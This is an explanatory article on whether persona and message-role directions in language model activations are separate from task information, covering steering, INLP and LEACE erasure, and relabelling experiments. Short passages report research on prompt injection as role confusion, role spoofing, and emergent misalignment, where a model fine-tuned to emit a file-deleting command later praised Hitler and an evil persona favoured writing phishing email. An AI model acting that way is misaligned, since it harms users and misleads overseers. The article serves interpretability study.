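# Role and persona directions in language model activations, and whether they are separate from task information

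## What role directions are and what is claimed about them

A language model uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, and it holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers record information about the subject under discussion and about the speaker, such as whether a sentence came from the user or the model, or which character the model is playing. A role direction is a pattern in the activations whose strength tracks the information about the speaker. Role directions interest researchers because they could be used to control a model's manner, or how readily it accepts what it reads, without retraining. The stronger claim is that role information is largely separate from the information the model needs for its task, so that changing the role changes what the model does but not the information it works from.

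A model given the instruction "You are an assistant." and asked for 5 × 16 replies that the product is 80. Given "You are a frustrated assistant." instead, it may also complain about the question, but the answer should still be 80. Both instructions come from *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026), which studies how models store such personas. If, as claimed, models store the persona separately from task information, one could change something inside the model to increase or decrease the complaining while the answer stays 80.

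### How a transformer carries information

Today's chat models are almost all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers: 2,304 of them in Google's small Gemma 2-2B, 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, and the layers between them, called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), transform each vector on its own. Each layer adds its output to the vector and does not overwrite it, so after n layers the vector is

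h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

where e is the token's starting vector and each o is the output of one layer. This running sum is the residual stream. Its value for a token at a given layer is the activation there, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no computing itself, and layers affect one another only by adding to it and reading from it. Each layer reads its input through a linear map, which can respond to some combinations of the stream's numbers and ignore others. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to parts of the space that do not overlap and never interact. What a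 layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

The idea that role might have its own channel comes from this picture, which describes what the architecture permits. Elhage and colleagues worked it out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They also noted, however, that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one, which makes dimensions scarce and sharing likely. *Talking Heads* later found that early layers in real models write features into small subspaces that later layers read, but those features helped two models pick items out of a context and had nothing to do with roles.

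Because the residual stream is linear, no single number in an activation has to correspond to a property. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly the same. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length 1. The dot product h·v gives the amount of an activation h that lies along a direction v, and researchers read it as the strength of some property. Several directions and all their linear combinations make up a subspace.

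### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest way to find a direction for frustration is the difference in means. Run a few hundred maths problems under each of the two instructions, record the activations, and compute

v = mean(h, frustrated) − mean(h, plain)

scaled to length 1. The problems are the same on both sides, so their average contribution cancels and the average effect of the instruction remains. The other common method is a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell the two conditions apart from activations alone. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the frustrated runs and close to 0 for the plain ones. The vector w then serves as the direction.

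These methods can give different directions for the same persona, because one computes the average shift between the groups and the other finds the boundary that best divides them. For a persona that uses emoji, Malik and ElSherief found a cosine of 0.763 between the first direction from their probe and the difference in means (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle).

Once a researcher has a direction, steering means adding a multiple of it while the model runs:

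h′ = h + αv

Projecting out means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

so that nothing remains for later layers to pick up in that direction. Later layers can write the component back, however, which is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies the subtraction at all 80 layers of the model it examines.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Let h = (3, 5), where the 3 represents frustration and the 5 represents whatever the model needs to reach 80, and let v = (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 5), and projecting out v gives (0, 5). Neither operation changes the second number, because the second component of v is zero. The geometry alone cannot show whether a trained model separates the two kinds of information this cleanly, or whether its later layers keep them separate.

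A persona may also need more than one direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) handles this case: train a probe, project out its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until a linear probe does no better than a coin toss. Malik and ElSherief use it to split each activation into a persona part and a remainder, which they call content, and then rescale the persona part:

h′ = h_content + β·h_persona

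At β = 1 nothing changes, at 0 the persona part disappears, and at 2 it doubles. The label "content" is slightly too strong, because the remainder is whatever the probes did not remove, and only further tests can show whether it holds everything the task requires.

### Three things called role

"Role" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a result about one of them does not automatically hold for another. (The roles that linguists assign within a sentence, such as agent and patient, are a different matter again.)

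A message role is the source that a chat template assigns to a piece of text. The model receives a conversation as one long string, and the template inserts markers to show where each message starts and ends and whether it belongs to the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant or a tool such as a calculator. Many templates also mark off the model's own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) plant a false statement, such as that 5 × 16 is 96, in a model's reasoning. They then present the same statement, byte for byte, as a user message, a calculator's output or a stored memory, so that only its apparent source changes.

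A persona is the character, manner or professional identity that a model adopts through instructions or training. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters from vast amounts of text, and later training selects one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links this character to a single direction. Malik and ElSherief use the word "persona" more loosely, to include a frustrated assistant, one that writes only in capitals and one that replies only in Chinese. Several of their personas are closer to formatting instructions than to characters, and success with capitals is weak evidence about how a model plays a doctor or a villain.

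Message role and persona can vary independently. The plain and the frustrated replies to 5 × 16 both carry the assistant's marker, and a user can be frustrated too. But the two may still mix inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models rely more on a passage's style than on its markers to identify who is speaking.

A role can also be the job of one agent in a team, where several copies of a model divide the work and one plans, another writes and a third checks. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) uses a similar idea, the "functional role", which a prompt may specify. An assistive role edits existing content, and a creative role generates new content from a concept. However, that work infers the role from the finished text, not from activations. A job given in a prompt resembles a persona,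 and message roles are also involved when one agent's output reaches another as a user or tool message. But a job usually changes the task. An agent that must work out 5 × 16 and an agent that must check somebody's claim that the answer is 96 need partly different information, so there is less reason to expect role and task to be cleanly separate. Experimental findings about personas extend to agent teams only by analogy.

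### Separation, modulation and preservation

The claim about role directions contains three statements, each of which could be true while another is false.

Separation means that a probe can read role from directions that the model does not need for content. In the running example, some direction would distinguish the frustrated runs from the plain ones, and the model would not rely on it to hold 5, 16 or 80. A successful probe supports only the claim that role can be read, and it may have found something other than role. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman describes probes that learned to tell true statements from false ones but did far worse on negated versions of the same statements, with some scoring below chance. They had picked up a feature that went along with truth in the training data. Persona probes could fail in the same way. Malik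 and ElSherief average activations over the whole input, including the persona instruction, so a probe might do well by detecting traces of the word "frustrated" without finding anything that governs the tone of the reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), which studies message roles, avoids one version of this problem by training its probes on conversations whose turns consist of random tokens, so the probes cannot rely on topic.

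Modulation is the claim that a change along the role direction changes behaviour. It does not follow from separation, because an activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Yetman argues that to show use, researchers must intervene on the internal state and check whether behaviour changes in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. If the frustration direction modulates behaviour, increasing it should produce more grumbling and decreasing it should produce a calmer reply. The intervention also needs a control, since a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares each candidate direction against 100 random directions of matched size and 10 directions built from irrelevant pairs of tokens. One of its results is that a direction can detect a behaviour perfectly but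 hardly control it.

Preservation is the claim that the task information is intact after the change. This distinguishes a role direction from other directions that affect the model's behavior. Yetman gives the example of a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. When researchers added a vector that flipped one piece from "yours" to "mine" in the model's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The intervention worked because it changed the task information. An equivalent change for 5 × 16 would turn the 16 into a 17 and the answer into 85, whereas turning up frustration should not alter the problem in this way.

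One way to test whether a direction leaves task information intact is to check whether the model's answers stay correct. Galeone and colleagues did this for output format. When asked for JSON, Gemma 2-2B usually wraps it in code-formatting marks. Adding a single direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the marks every time on a set of sums such as 73 + 28, and every answer stayed correct. They call this kind of behaviour an overlay, meaning that it can change while the content stays the same. The claim about role directions is, in effect, that frustration or authorship is also an overlay. Roles are a harder case than format, though, and the sums were deliberately trivial.

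Right answers are an imperfect test because a model's output doesn't always reflect the information inside it. An assistant told to refuse never writes 80, whether or not it has computed it. A model may also write 80 after an intervention has damaged one copy of the information, because another route through the network supplied it. Yetman notes that such redundancy is common in neural networks. A more direct check, which he takes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, is to train a separate probe for the property that should survive and see whether its predictions are about the same after the intervention. If a probe could decode the product, 80, from the activations before the intervention increased frustration, it should still decode 80 afterwards.

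The available evidence bears unevenly on the three statements:

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the activation space | Whether separation is possible, and what it would guarantee | How trained models actually arrange their activations |
| Experiments with fixed wording | Whether a change of role alone changes behaviour | Whether any direction carries the effect |
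| Probes | Separation | Whether the model uses what the probe finds |
| Steering | Modulation, and preservation where researchers also score the answers | Whether a correct answer reflects intact information |
| Removing or rescaling a subspace | All three, given fresh probes and separate scores for manner and answer | What survives in a form that linear probes miss |
| Tests of the model's beliefs | Preservation, where the task information is a matter of fact | Whether a changed statement reflects a changed belief |
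| Failed or mixed interventions | Where separation does not bring modulation or preservation | Whether a better direction would have worked |

The relabelling experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the last column can matter. Models named and rejected the false product far more often when it appeared to come from someone else, and they often reached the right final answer even when they did not mention the error. It looks very much as if relabelling changed the models' behaviour without changing the information they had. However, a probe on the final layer could not predict which trials would include a correction, so the experiment does not identify a direction.

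## What separate directions do and do not guarantee

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for frustration, and it is at a right angle to the direction that a later layer reads when the model works out 5 × 16. The right angle guarantees something much weaker than independence between frustration and the arithmetic.

### Splitting an activation into role and remainder

Any activation h splits into a part along the role direction v and a remainder r at a right angle to it:

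h = (h·v)v + r

Let t be the direction that a later layer reads for the task. Projecting out the role leaves only r, so the task reading becomes

t·r = t·h − (h·v)(t·v)

The last term is the damage to the task. It is zero for every activation only if the two directions are orthogonal (t·v = 0). The same condition applies to steering, because adding αv changes the task reading by α(t·v).

If the role direction is v = (1, 0, 0) and the activation is h = (2, 1, 0), the role strength is 2, and projecting out the role direction leaves (0, 1, 0). If the task direction is (0, 1, 0), the task reading is 1 both before and after the projection. If the task direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the role direction, the reading falls from 2.0 to 0.8 because the role component contributed 1.2.

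Even when the task direction is orthogonal, the projection can change the task reading, because transformer layers usually normalise an activation to a roughly standard length before using it. The original h has length √5, or about 2.236, so rescaling it to length 1 gives a reading of 0.447 along the orthogonal task direction. After the projection the vector is (0, 1, 0), which already has length 1, so the reading is 1.

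| Task direction | Reading before | Reading after projecting out the role |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0), with the activation scaled to length 1 | 0.447 | 1 |

In general, if the role part makes up a fraction f of the activation's squared length, removing it multiplies every orthogonal reading by 1/√(1 − f). In the example f is 0.8, which is extreme. At 0.01 the readings grow by a negligible half a percent. Steering has the opposite effect. Adding 2v to the example gives (4, 1, 0) and lowers the normalised task reading to 0.243. The factor is the same for all orthogonal readings, so it cannot by itself move 85 ahead of 80. But attention weights and MLP units respond to the size of a reading as well as its rank, so a strong intervention on the role can disturb the task even if it changes nothing along the task direction.

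Repeated projection makes this worse. Each step shortens the vector, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out, and enough steps would shrink it to nothing.

### How close to a right angle chance comes

Measured directions are almost never exactly orthogonal, so papers report small cosines. Judging whether a cosine is small requires knowing how large it would be for a random direction. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. If the axes are chosen so that the first k span a given subspace, the squared cosine between the vector and that subspace is the sum of the first k squared coordinates, so its expected value is k/d.

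Two random directions in Gemma 2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, have a typical cosine of 1/48, or about 0.02. In Llama-3-8B the typical cosine is 1/64. A role direction and a task direction with a cosine of 0.02 are about as close to orthogonal as two random directions. This is compatible with separation, but it is little evidence that training put role and task in different places. The typical cosine between a random direction and a subspace rises with the subspace's dimension. For a 100-dimensional task subspace in Llama-3-8B it is about 0.16, so a role direction can be nearly orthogonal to each of 100 task directions and still overlap noticeably with their span.

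The k/d figure assumes that all directions are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Directions estimated from them therefore tend to share high-variance components. A fairer comparison uses other directions from the same model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) makes this comparison with vectors that change models' risk-taking behavior and vectors that change how models describe themselves. The average absolute cosine was 0.41 higher between vectors of the same kind than between vectors of different kinds.

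The angle between two directions can also depend on the coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If we double the first coordinate and halve every weight that reads it, the computation stays the same, but the vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out where a transformer permits such recoding. Inside a standard attention head, any invertible recoding of the queries leaves the output unchanged if the keys undergo a matching one, so a cosine measured there depends on an arbitrary choice of how the weights store the computation. This recoding doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fact that one can also recode the final activations and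 the word vectors together without changing any next-word probability. Some researchers adjust angles for the covariance of the data because, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, correlations can distort ordinary angles between separable concepts.

Yao and colleagues distinguish a displacement, such as a steering vector, from a readout, such as a probe. If a matrix A recodes the activations, a displacement v becomes Av and a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw, so the product w·v stays the same. The side effect of steering, α(t·v), is therefore the same in all coordinates, provided that v is the vector the researcher adds and t is what a layer actually reads. The cosine between two steering vectors, or between two probes, can change with the coordinates.

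The angle between two directions can also change from layer to layer. In *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes at once, the vectors for the same two attributes were nearly orthogonal at some layers and strongly opposed at others. Directions that are orthogonal at layer 12, for example, may not be orthogonal at layer 25, and an intervention at layer 12 also affects layer 25.

### Orthogonal but dependent

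Two orthogonal axes can carry the same information. For example, a data set might pair every frustrated prompt with a hard problem and every plain prompt with an easy one. If the first coordinate records frustration and the second records difficulty, half of the activations are (1, 1, 0) and half are (−1, −1, 0). The axes are at a right angle, but you can still determine the role from the difficulty alone.

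Mutual information measures this dependence. In the notation that Yetman uses,

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is what remains of it once Y is known. Here the uncertainty about the role is 1 bit, and knowing the difficulty removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If hard and easy problems were equally common under both instructions, it would be 0. The angle between the axes is 90 degrees either way.

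Zero correlation between the role and task readings does not guarantee that they are independent. If the role reading is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the task reading is its square, their covariance is zero even though the role reading determines the task reading.

Removing a role's direction can leave the role detectable from task information that correlates with it. In the data set above, projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and a probe can still pick out the frustrated prompts perfectly. A researcher who kept removing directions until the probe failed would also delete the second coordinate, which encodes the problem's difficulty. Running the same problems under both instructions prevents this, but only for properties that the design balances.

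The claim about role directions has to be stated in terms of interventions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* formalizes this as causal selectivity, Pr(z | h + αv) = Pr(z | h), which means that adding any amount of v does not change the probability of an unrelated attribute z. (Its definition concerns the final activation, from which the model computes its output.) Experiments have to show whether a small angle-based overlap predicts this kind of selectivity, and the results from personality steering are not encouraging. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) forced the directions for different traits to be orthogonal, but steering one trait still affected others, and steering sometimes became weaker. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing orthogonality substantially weakened steering, and its method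 now separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

Similar vectors can also have different effects. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.601, but adding the nervous vector raised nervousness much more than carelessness. These experiments show that the angle between two vectors is a poor substitute for testing what an intervention does. They compared traits with each other, not with a task such as arithmetic, so they don't settle whether role and task information are separate.

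### Erasing a property with INLP and LEACE

A researcher can also remove everything a linear probe could use to identify the role and see what remains, instead of looking at angles. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP for this purpose, with gender as the main example. INLP repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction. Each projection moves the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors h with w·h = 0 for a probe with weights w, so that probe becomes useless. The cycle ends when no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common value. For a property with two values, each new classifier's direction is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, and each round removes at most one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors for 7,500 male-biased, 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier separated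 the two genders perfectly at the start, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds.

Removing one probe's direction is rarely enough, because that direction need not match the difference between the group means. For the emoji persona, Malik and ElSherief report a cosine of 0.763 between the two, so projecting out the probe's direction leaves √(1 − 0.763²), or about 65%, of the distance between the means, which the next probe can use.

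Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess if and only if the groups have different means. This holds for losses that are convex in the prediction, as the usual ones are. Convexity implies that replacing a probe's outputs within each group by their average can't raise the expected loss. Because the probe is linear, that average is its output at the group's mean. If all the means are equal, the average is the same for every group, so the averaged outputs amount to a constant guess. The original probe therefore can't do better than the best constant guess.

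For a property with two values, then, only one direction needs to be removed, the difference in means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that removing it with a single projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disrupted the rest of the space less.

There are still many ways to remove one direction, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average. It first whitens them, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then projects out the property and undoes the whitening. With two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, the whole procedure reduces to

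h′ = h − [ m·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / m·Σ⁻¹m ] m

where m is the difference in means and μ the overall average. The fraction is a probe reading, and the probe, Σ⁻¹m, allows for correlations between coordinates. The edit then moves the activation along m. LEACE thus reads with one vector and subtracts another, whereas ordinary projection uses the same vector for both jobs.

LEACE can erase a property by removing far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (18 tags, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the property readable, while LEACE removed 17. By the k/d rule, a random direction would lose about 47% of its squared length when 360 dimensions are removed, and about 2% when 17 are. Removing 360 dimensions will therefore damage almost any information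 in the activations, even if it is unrelated to part of speech. INLP-based persona methods such as PaSS carry the same risk in proportion to the number of rounds they need.

Changes in behaviour after an erasure therefore need a control. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the model depended on the information. But SAL, another method that prevents linear probes from detecting the erased property, raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to additional damage that SAL did to other features. Someone using SAL alone would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on part of speech.

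LEACE does not take the task into account. Keeping the edit small is a reasonable precaution, but even a small edit might alter exactly the information needed for the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition, that the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label must stay the same. Their method, SPLICE, satisfies both conditions whenever the role and task subspaces share no direction after whitening. LEACE satisfies the second only if the two subspaces are orthogonal after whitening, and being orthogonal before whitening is not enough.

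They also prove that if two methods erase the same directions, a new linear probe, trained without a penalty on the size of its weights, will make the same predictions after either. An existing readout that isn't retrained generally won't, and the later layers of a language model are readouts of this kind. If a new probe can still recover 80 from the edited activations, the product survives in some form, but the model's own layers may no longer be able to read it. It therefore makes sense to test preservation with the original probe as well.

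### What linear erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear probe may still tell two groups apart when their means are equal. Suppose plain prompts produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and frustrated ones produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can improve on guessing, but the product of the two coordinates is always 1 for plain prompts and −1 for frustrated ones. A small neural network can learn this rule. After the 35 rounds of INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the same word vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

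The limits of linear erasure matter more for language models than for the linear classifiers that INLP was designed to protect against, because a transformer's MLP layers are non-linear and may still use role information that no linear probe can detect. Unchanged behaviour after an erasure therefore does not show that the role had no influence on it. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing all non-linear recovery of a concept without destroying other information is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

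Even a linear score can sometimes distinguish two groups that have the same mean. Suppose that, along some direction, plain prompts always score 0, while frustrated prompts score 1 75% of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so an ordinary logistic probe would give the score no weight. But a simple cut-off at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of a balanced sample correctly, and a random frustrated prompt scores higher than a random plain one 75% of the time. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), this kind of ranking signal can remain when the group means are equal.

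Averages over a whole data set can also hide differences within it. Frustration might raise a reading on arithmetic prompts and lower it on history prompts, so the two effects cancel. Ravfogel and colleagues describe an equivalent case for gender, where a probe cannot recover gender across a data set of many professions, but a probe trained on nurses alone can. They therefore train each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* requires the guarantee to hold within each class of the task. A role direction that must work across different tasks needs this stricter test, since a probe that performs at chance on mixed prompts may do well on arithmetic alone.

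### Two ways to change behaviour without task information

Even if a role direction passes all of these tests and contains no information about 5, 16 or 80, it could still change the model's behaviour in at least two ways, with different implications for the task.

Adding a role direction v could change each word's output score by a fixed amount, whatever the question. Setting aside the final normalisation, the score for a word with output vector u is u·h, where h is the final activation. Adding αv to h adds α(u·v) to that score. Suppose v adds 1 to the score of "Ugh" and nothing to "80" or "85". At α = 2, the odds of "Ugh" against "80" increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the odds of "80" against "85" stay the same. The reply becomes more irritable but the arithmetic doesn't change, as we would expect if the claim about role directions is right.

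The direction could also act as a gate that determines which later computations run. Take a role strength g of 0 or 1, a task quantity x between 0 and 5, and two units of a kind that MLP layers can implement:

A = max(0, x − 5g)
B = max(0, x − 5(1 − g))

With x = 3 and g = 0, A outputs 3 and B outputs 0. Setting g to 1 swaps the outputs. The value of x hasn't changed, and g contains no information about it, but x now reaches a different part of the network. If A led to answering the question and B led to looking for an error in it, changing the role would change what the model did with x.

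In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts that stated whether certain links between points in a graph were present, with an instruction to check one of the stated facts. They subtracted the average activations under "read fact 1" from those under "read fact 2", using only graphs for which both instructions had the same answer, so that the difference could not just encode the answer. They then added this difference at an early layer while the prompt still asked for fact 1. The models switched to fact 2, and attention heads that had responded mainly to changes in the first fact now responded more to the second. Normalisation alone can't explain this shift, because scaling down every response by the same factor would leave their relative sizes unchanged.

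Their vector encodes an instruction, so it is a task direction rather than a role direction. It does show that trained models have gates which an added vector can operate. It also shows that preserving information doesn't guarantee the model will use it. All the facts remained unaltered in the prompt, but the answer changed because the model used a different one. If a role direction gated attention in this way, an assistant could retain 5 and 16 and still base its reply on somebody's claim that the product is 96.

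One can tell the two mechanisms apart by changing a task fact with and without the role vector. Write f for a later layer's output and ε for the change that the new fact makes to the activation. A pure push satisfies

f(h + αv + ε) − f(h + αv) = f(h + ε) − f(h)

because the role adds the same amount in both cases and cancels. With a gate the two sides differ. Mohapatra and Bassett carried out a related test by fitting, for each prompt, one linear map from an earlier head's changes to a later head's response before the edit and another after it. Using the map for the current condition, instead of the average of the two, reduced the squared prediction error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. By this measure the edit reorganised later processing a good deal in one model and only slightly in the other.

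### The gateway hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, propose that persona directions are gates of this kind. They call them gateway features, meaning single directions that give access to a broad range of inferential paths already in the model's weights. The paper is a philosophical discussion of which parts of a language model, if any, we should count as minds, but the hypothesis makes empirical predictions.

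Beckmann and Butlin start from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in general. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes all the files in a folder. The model then said Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such training cannot plausibly have built new paths for dinner invitations, politics and medical advice, so those paths must already have existed. On their account, the training moved the model along a direction that made the paths accessible. They note that fine-tuning can do this literally, because a small adapter can learn to add a constant vector to the residual stream. If that vector lies along a persona direction, the training amounts to steering.

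If a persona direction acts as a gate, it should affect behaviour across unrelated contexts, and it seems to. This is weak evidence for a gate, because a direction that always made hostile words more likely would also affect behaviour whatever the topic.

The layers at which steering works are more informative. If a direction acts as a gate, it has to be set before the paths it controls begin, so steering should work in early layers but not in late ones, whereas a direction that pushes on the output should work in late layers too. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which steering worked in the middle layers and had almost no effect near the end. That fits a gate, but there is another possible explanation. Yao and colleagues point out that activations at two layers can have the same number of dimensions without sharing the same coordinates, so a direction found in the middle of a network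 might mean something else later on. Ruling this out would require estimating the direction again at each layer and confirming that it still separates the personas there.

The third prediction concerns directions that track what the model represents as true or which tasks it prefers. If the persona only filters how the model expresses its judgements, these directions should give the same readings under every persona. If the persona acts earlier, on the judgements themselves, the readings should change. Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that they change. Under the default assistant persona, a direction that tracked a model's preferences responded strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email, but under an evil persona it responded strongly to the phishing email. They cite a similar result for directions that track truth.

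Beckmann and Butlin suggest that sharing circuits among personas, with a few directions reserved for their differences, works best for a model of limited size. This is a good reason to expect distinct role directions. But if those directions also alter what the model treats as true, then changing the role changes the information the model uses, which would be a problem for the claim that role and task are separate.

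## Experiments that keep the words fixed and change only the role

It makes sense to check that role affects behaviour before looking for a role direction. The simplest test is to give a model the same words twice, change only the marker for who produced them, and compare the replies. This doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on commercial models.

### Relabelling a false claim

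Chen and colleagues used this design to study why models rarely correct errors in their own reasoning. They let a model work on a problem, inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into its reasoning, and let it continue for two turns. They kept only the problems where the model failed to correct the step, then told it to audit its reasoning and name any wrong intermediate result.

In the baseline condition, the model received only this audit instruction. In the other conditions, an identical copy of the false step came first, as a user message (with or without "Wait," before it), as calculator output, or in a system message inside a block tagged as memory. Qwen2.5-72B, itself one of the models tested, judged whether each reply explicitly identified the step as wrong. Replies that corrected the product without saying the step was wrong did not count.

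The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. The table shows how often models named the error in the baseline and how many percentage points each new source added. It omits the "Wait," version.

| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
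| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30.0% | +66.7 | no such role | +66.7 |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20.0% | +73.3 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53.3% | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | +80.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
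| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0% | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7% | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one new source produced a statistically significant increase, and in nine of those the increase remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest increase in each of the ten ranged from 23 to 93 points. In the other two settings, gpt-oss-20B on maths and Qwen2.5-72B on multiple-choice logic, the model already named most errors in the baseline, which left little room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, named the error in all 57 trials of a smaller check, including the baseline trials. All nine models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and the effect may be smaller in newer models that check their own work more thoroughly.

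The source whose errors were named most often also depended on the task. On maths, Llama named more errors when they appeared in memory than in a user message (87% against 60%), but on the ordering puzzles it named fewer (77% against 93%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model rejects a claim most reliably when the claim appears in a source where claims of that kind are usual. A general willingness to correct that rose or fell with role would not explain the reversal, because the sources should then rank in the same order on both tasks.

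### Role, wrapper and wording

Relabelling did not move the false step. The original stayed in the model's reasoning and the model saw a second copy, so repetition or recency could have caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by putting the second copy inside the model's reasoning as well, at the same late point in the conversation. They also varied how the copy was set apart from the surrounding text. These are the results on the same 30 maths problems:

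| How the model saw the second copy | Replies that named the error |
|---|---|
| No second copy (baseline) | 16.7% |
| Inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| In square brackets | 33.3% |
| After the prefix "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Inside a tag with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message, with a nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In a user message, with no tag | 43.3% |
| As calculator output | 43.3% |
| In a system message, tagged as memory | 70.0% |

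Repetition inside the reasoning added only 6.7 points, which is not significant, so it cannot explain the 70%. A boundary around the claim accounts for up to 23.3 points of the increase. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points, from 40.0% to 70.0%, to the system role.

That attribution is doubtful because the last step changes both the role and the wording of the tag. When the nonsense word "xqzy" replaced "memory" and the system role stayed the same, the rate was 30.0%, lower than for a tag with no role. A tag reading "retrieved" reached 63.3%. The system role therefore seems to need a meaningful label to have much effect. A plain user message, which adds no label, did better than the tag without a role on just one problem out of 30.

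The boundary and the label could therefore explain most of the improvement for this model and task. A plain user message produced much larger increases elsewhere: 60 points for Llama on maths and 93 on the puzzles. A boundary alone may not explain those, but Chen and colleagues ran the series of wrappers only on Qwen's maths problems.

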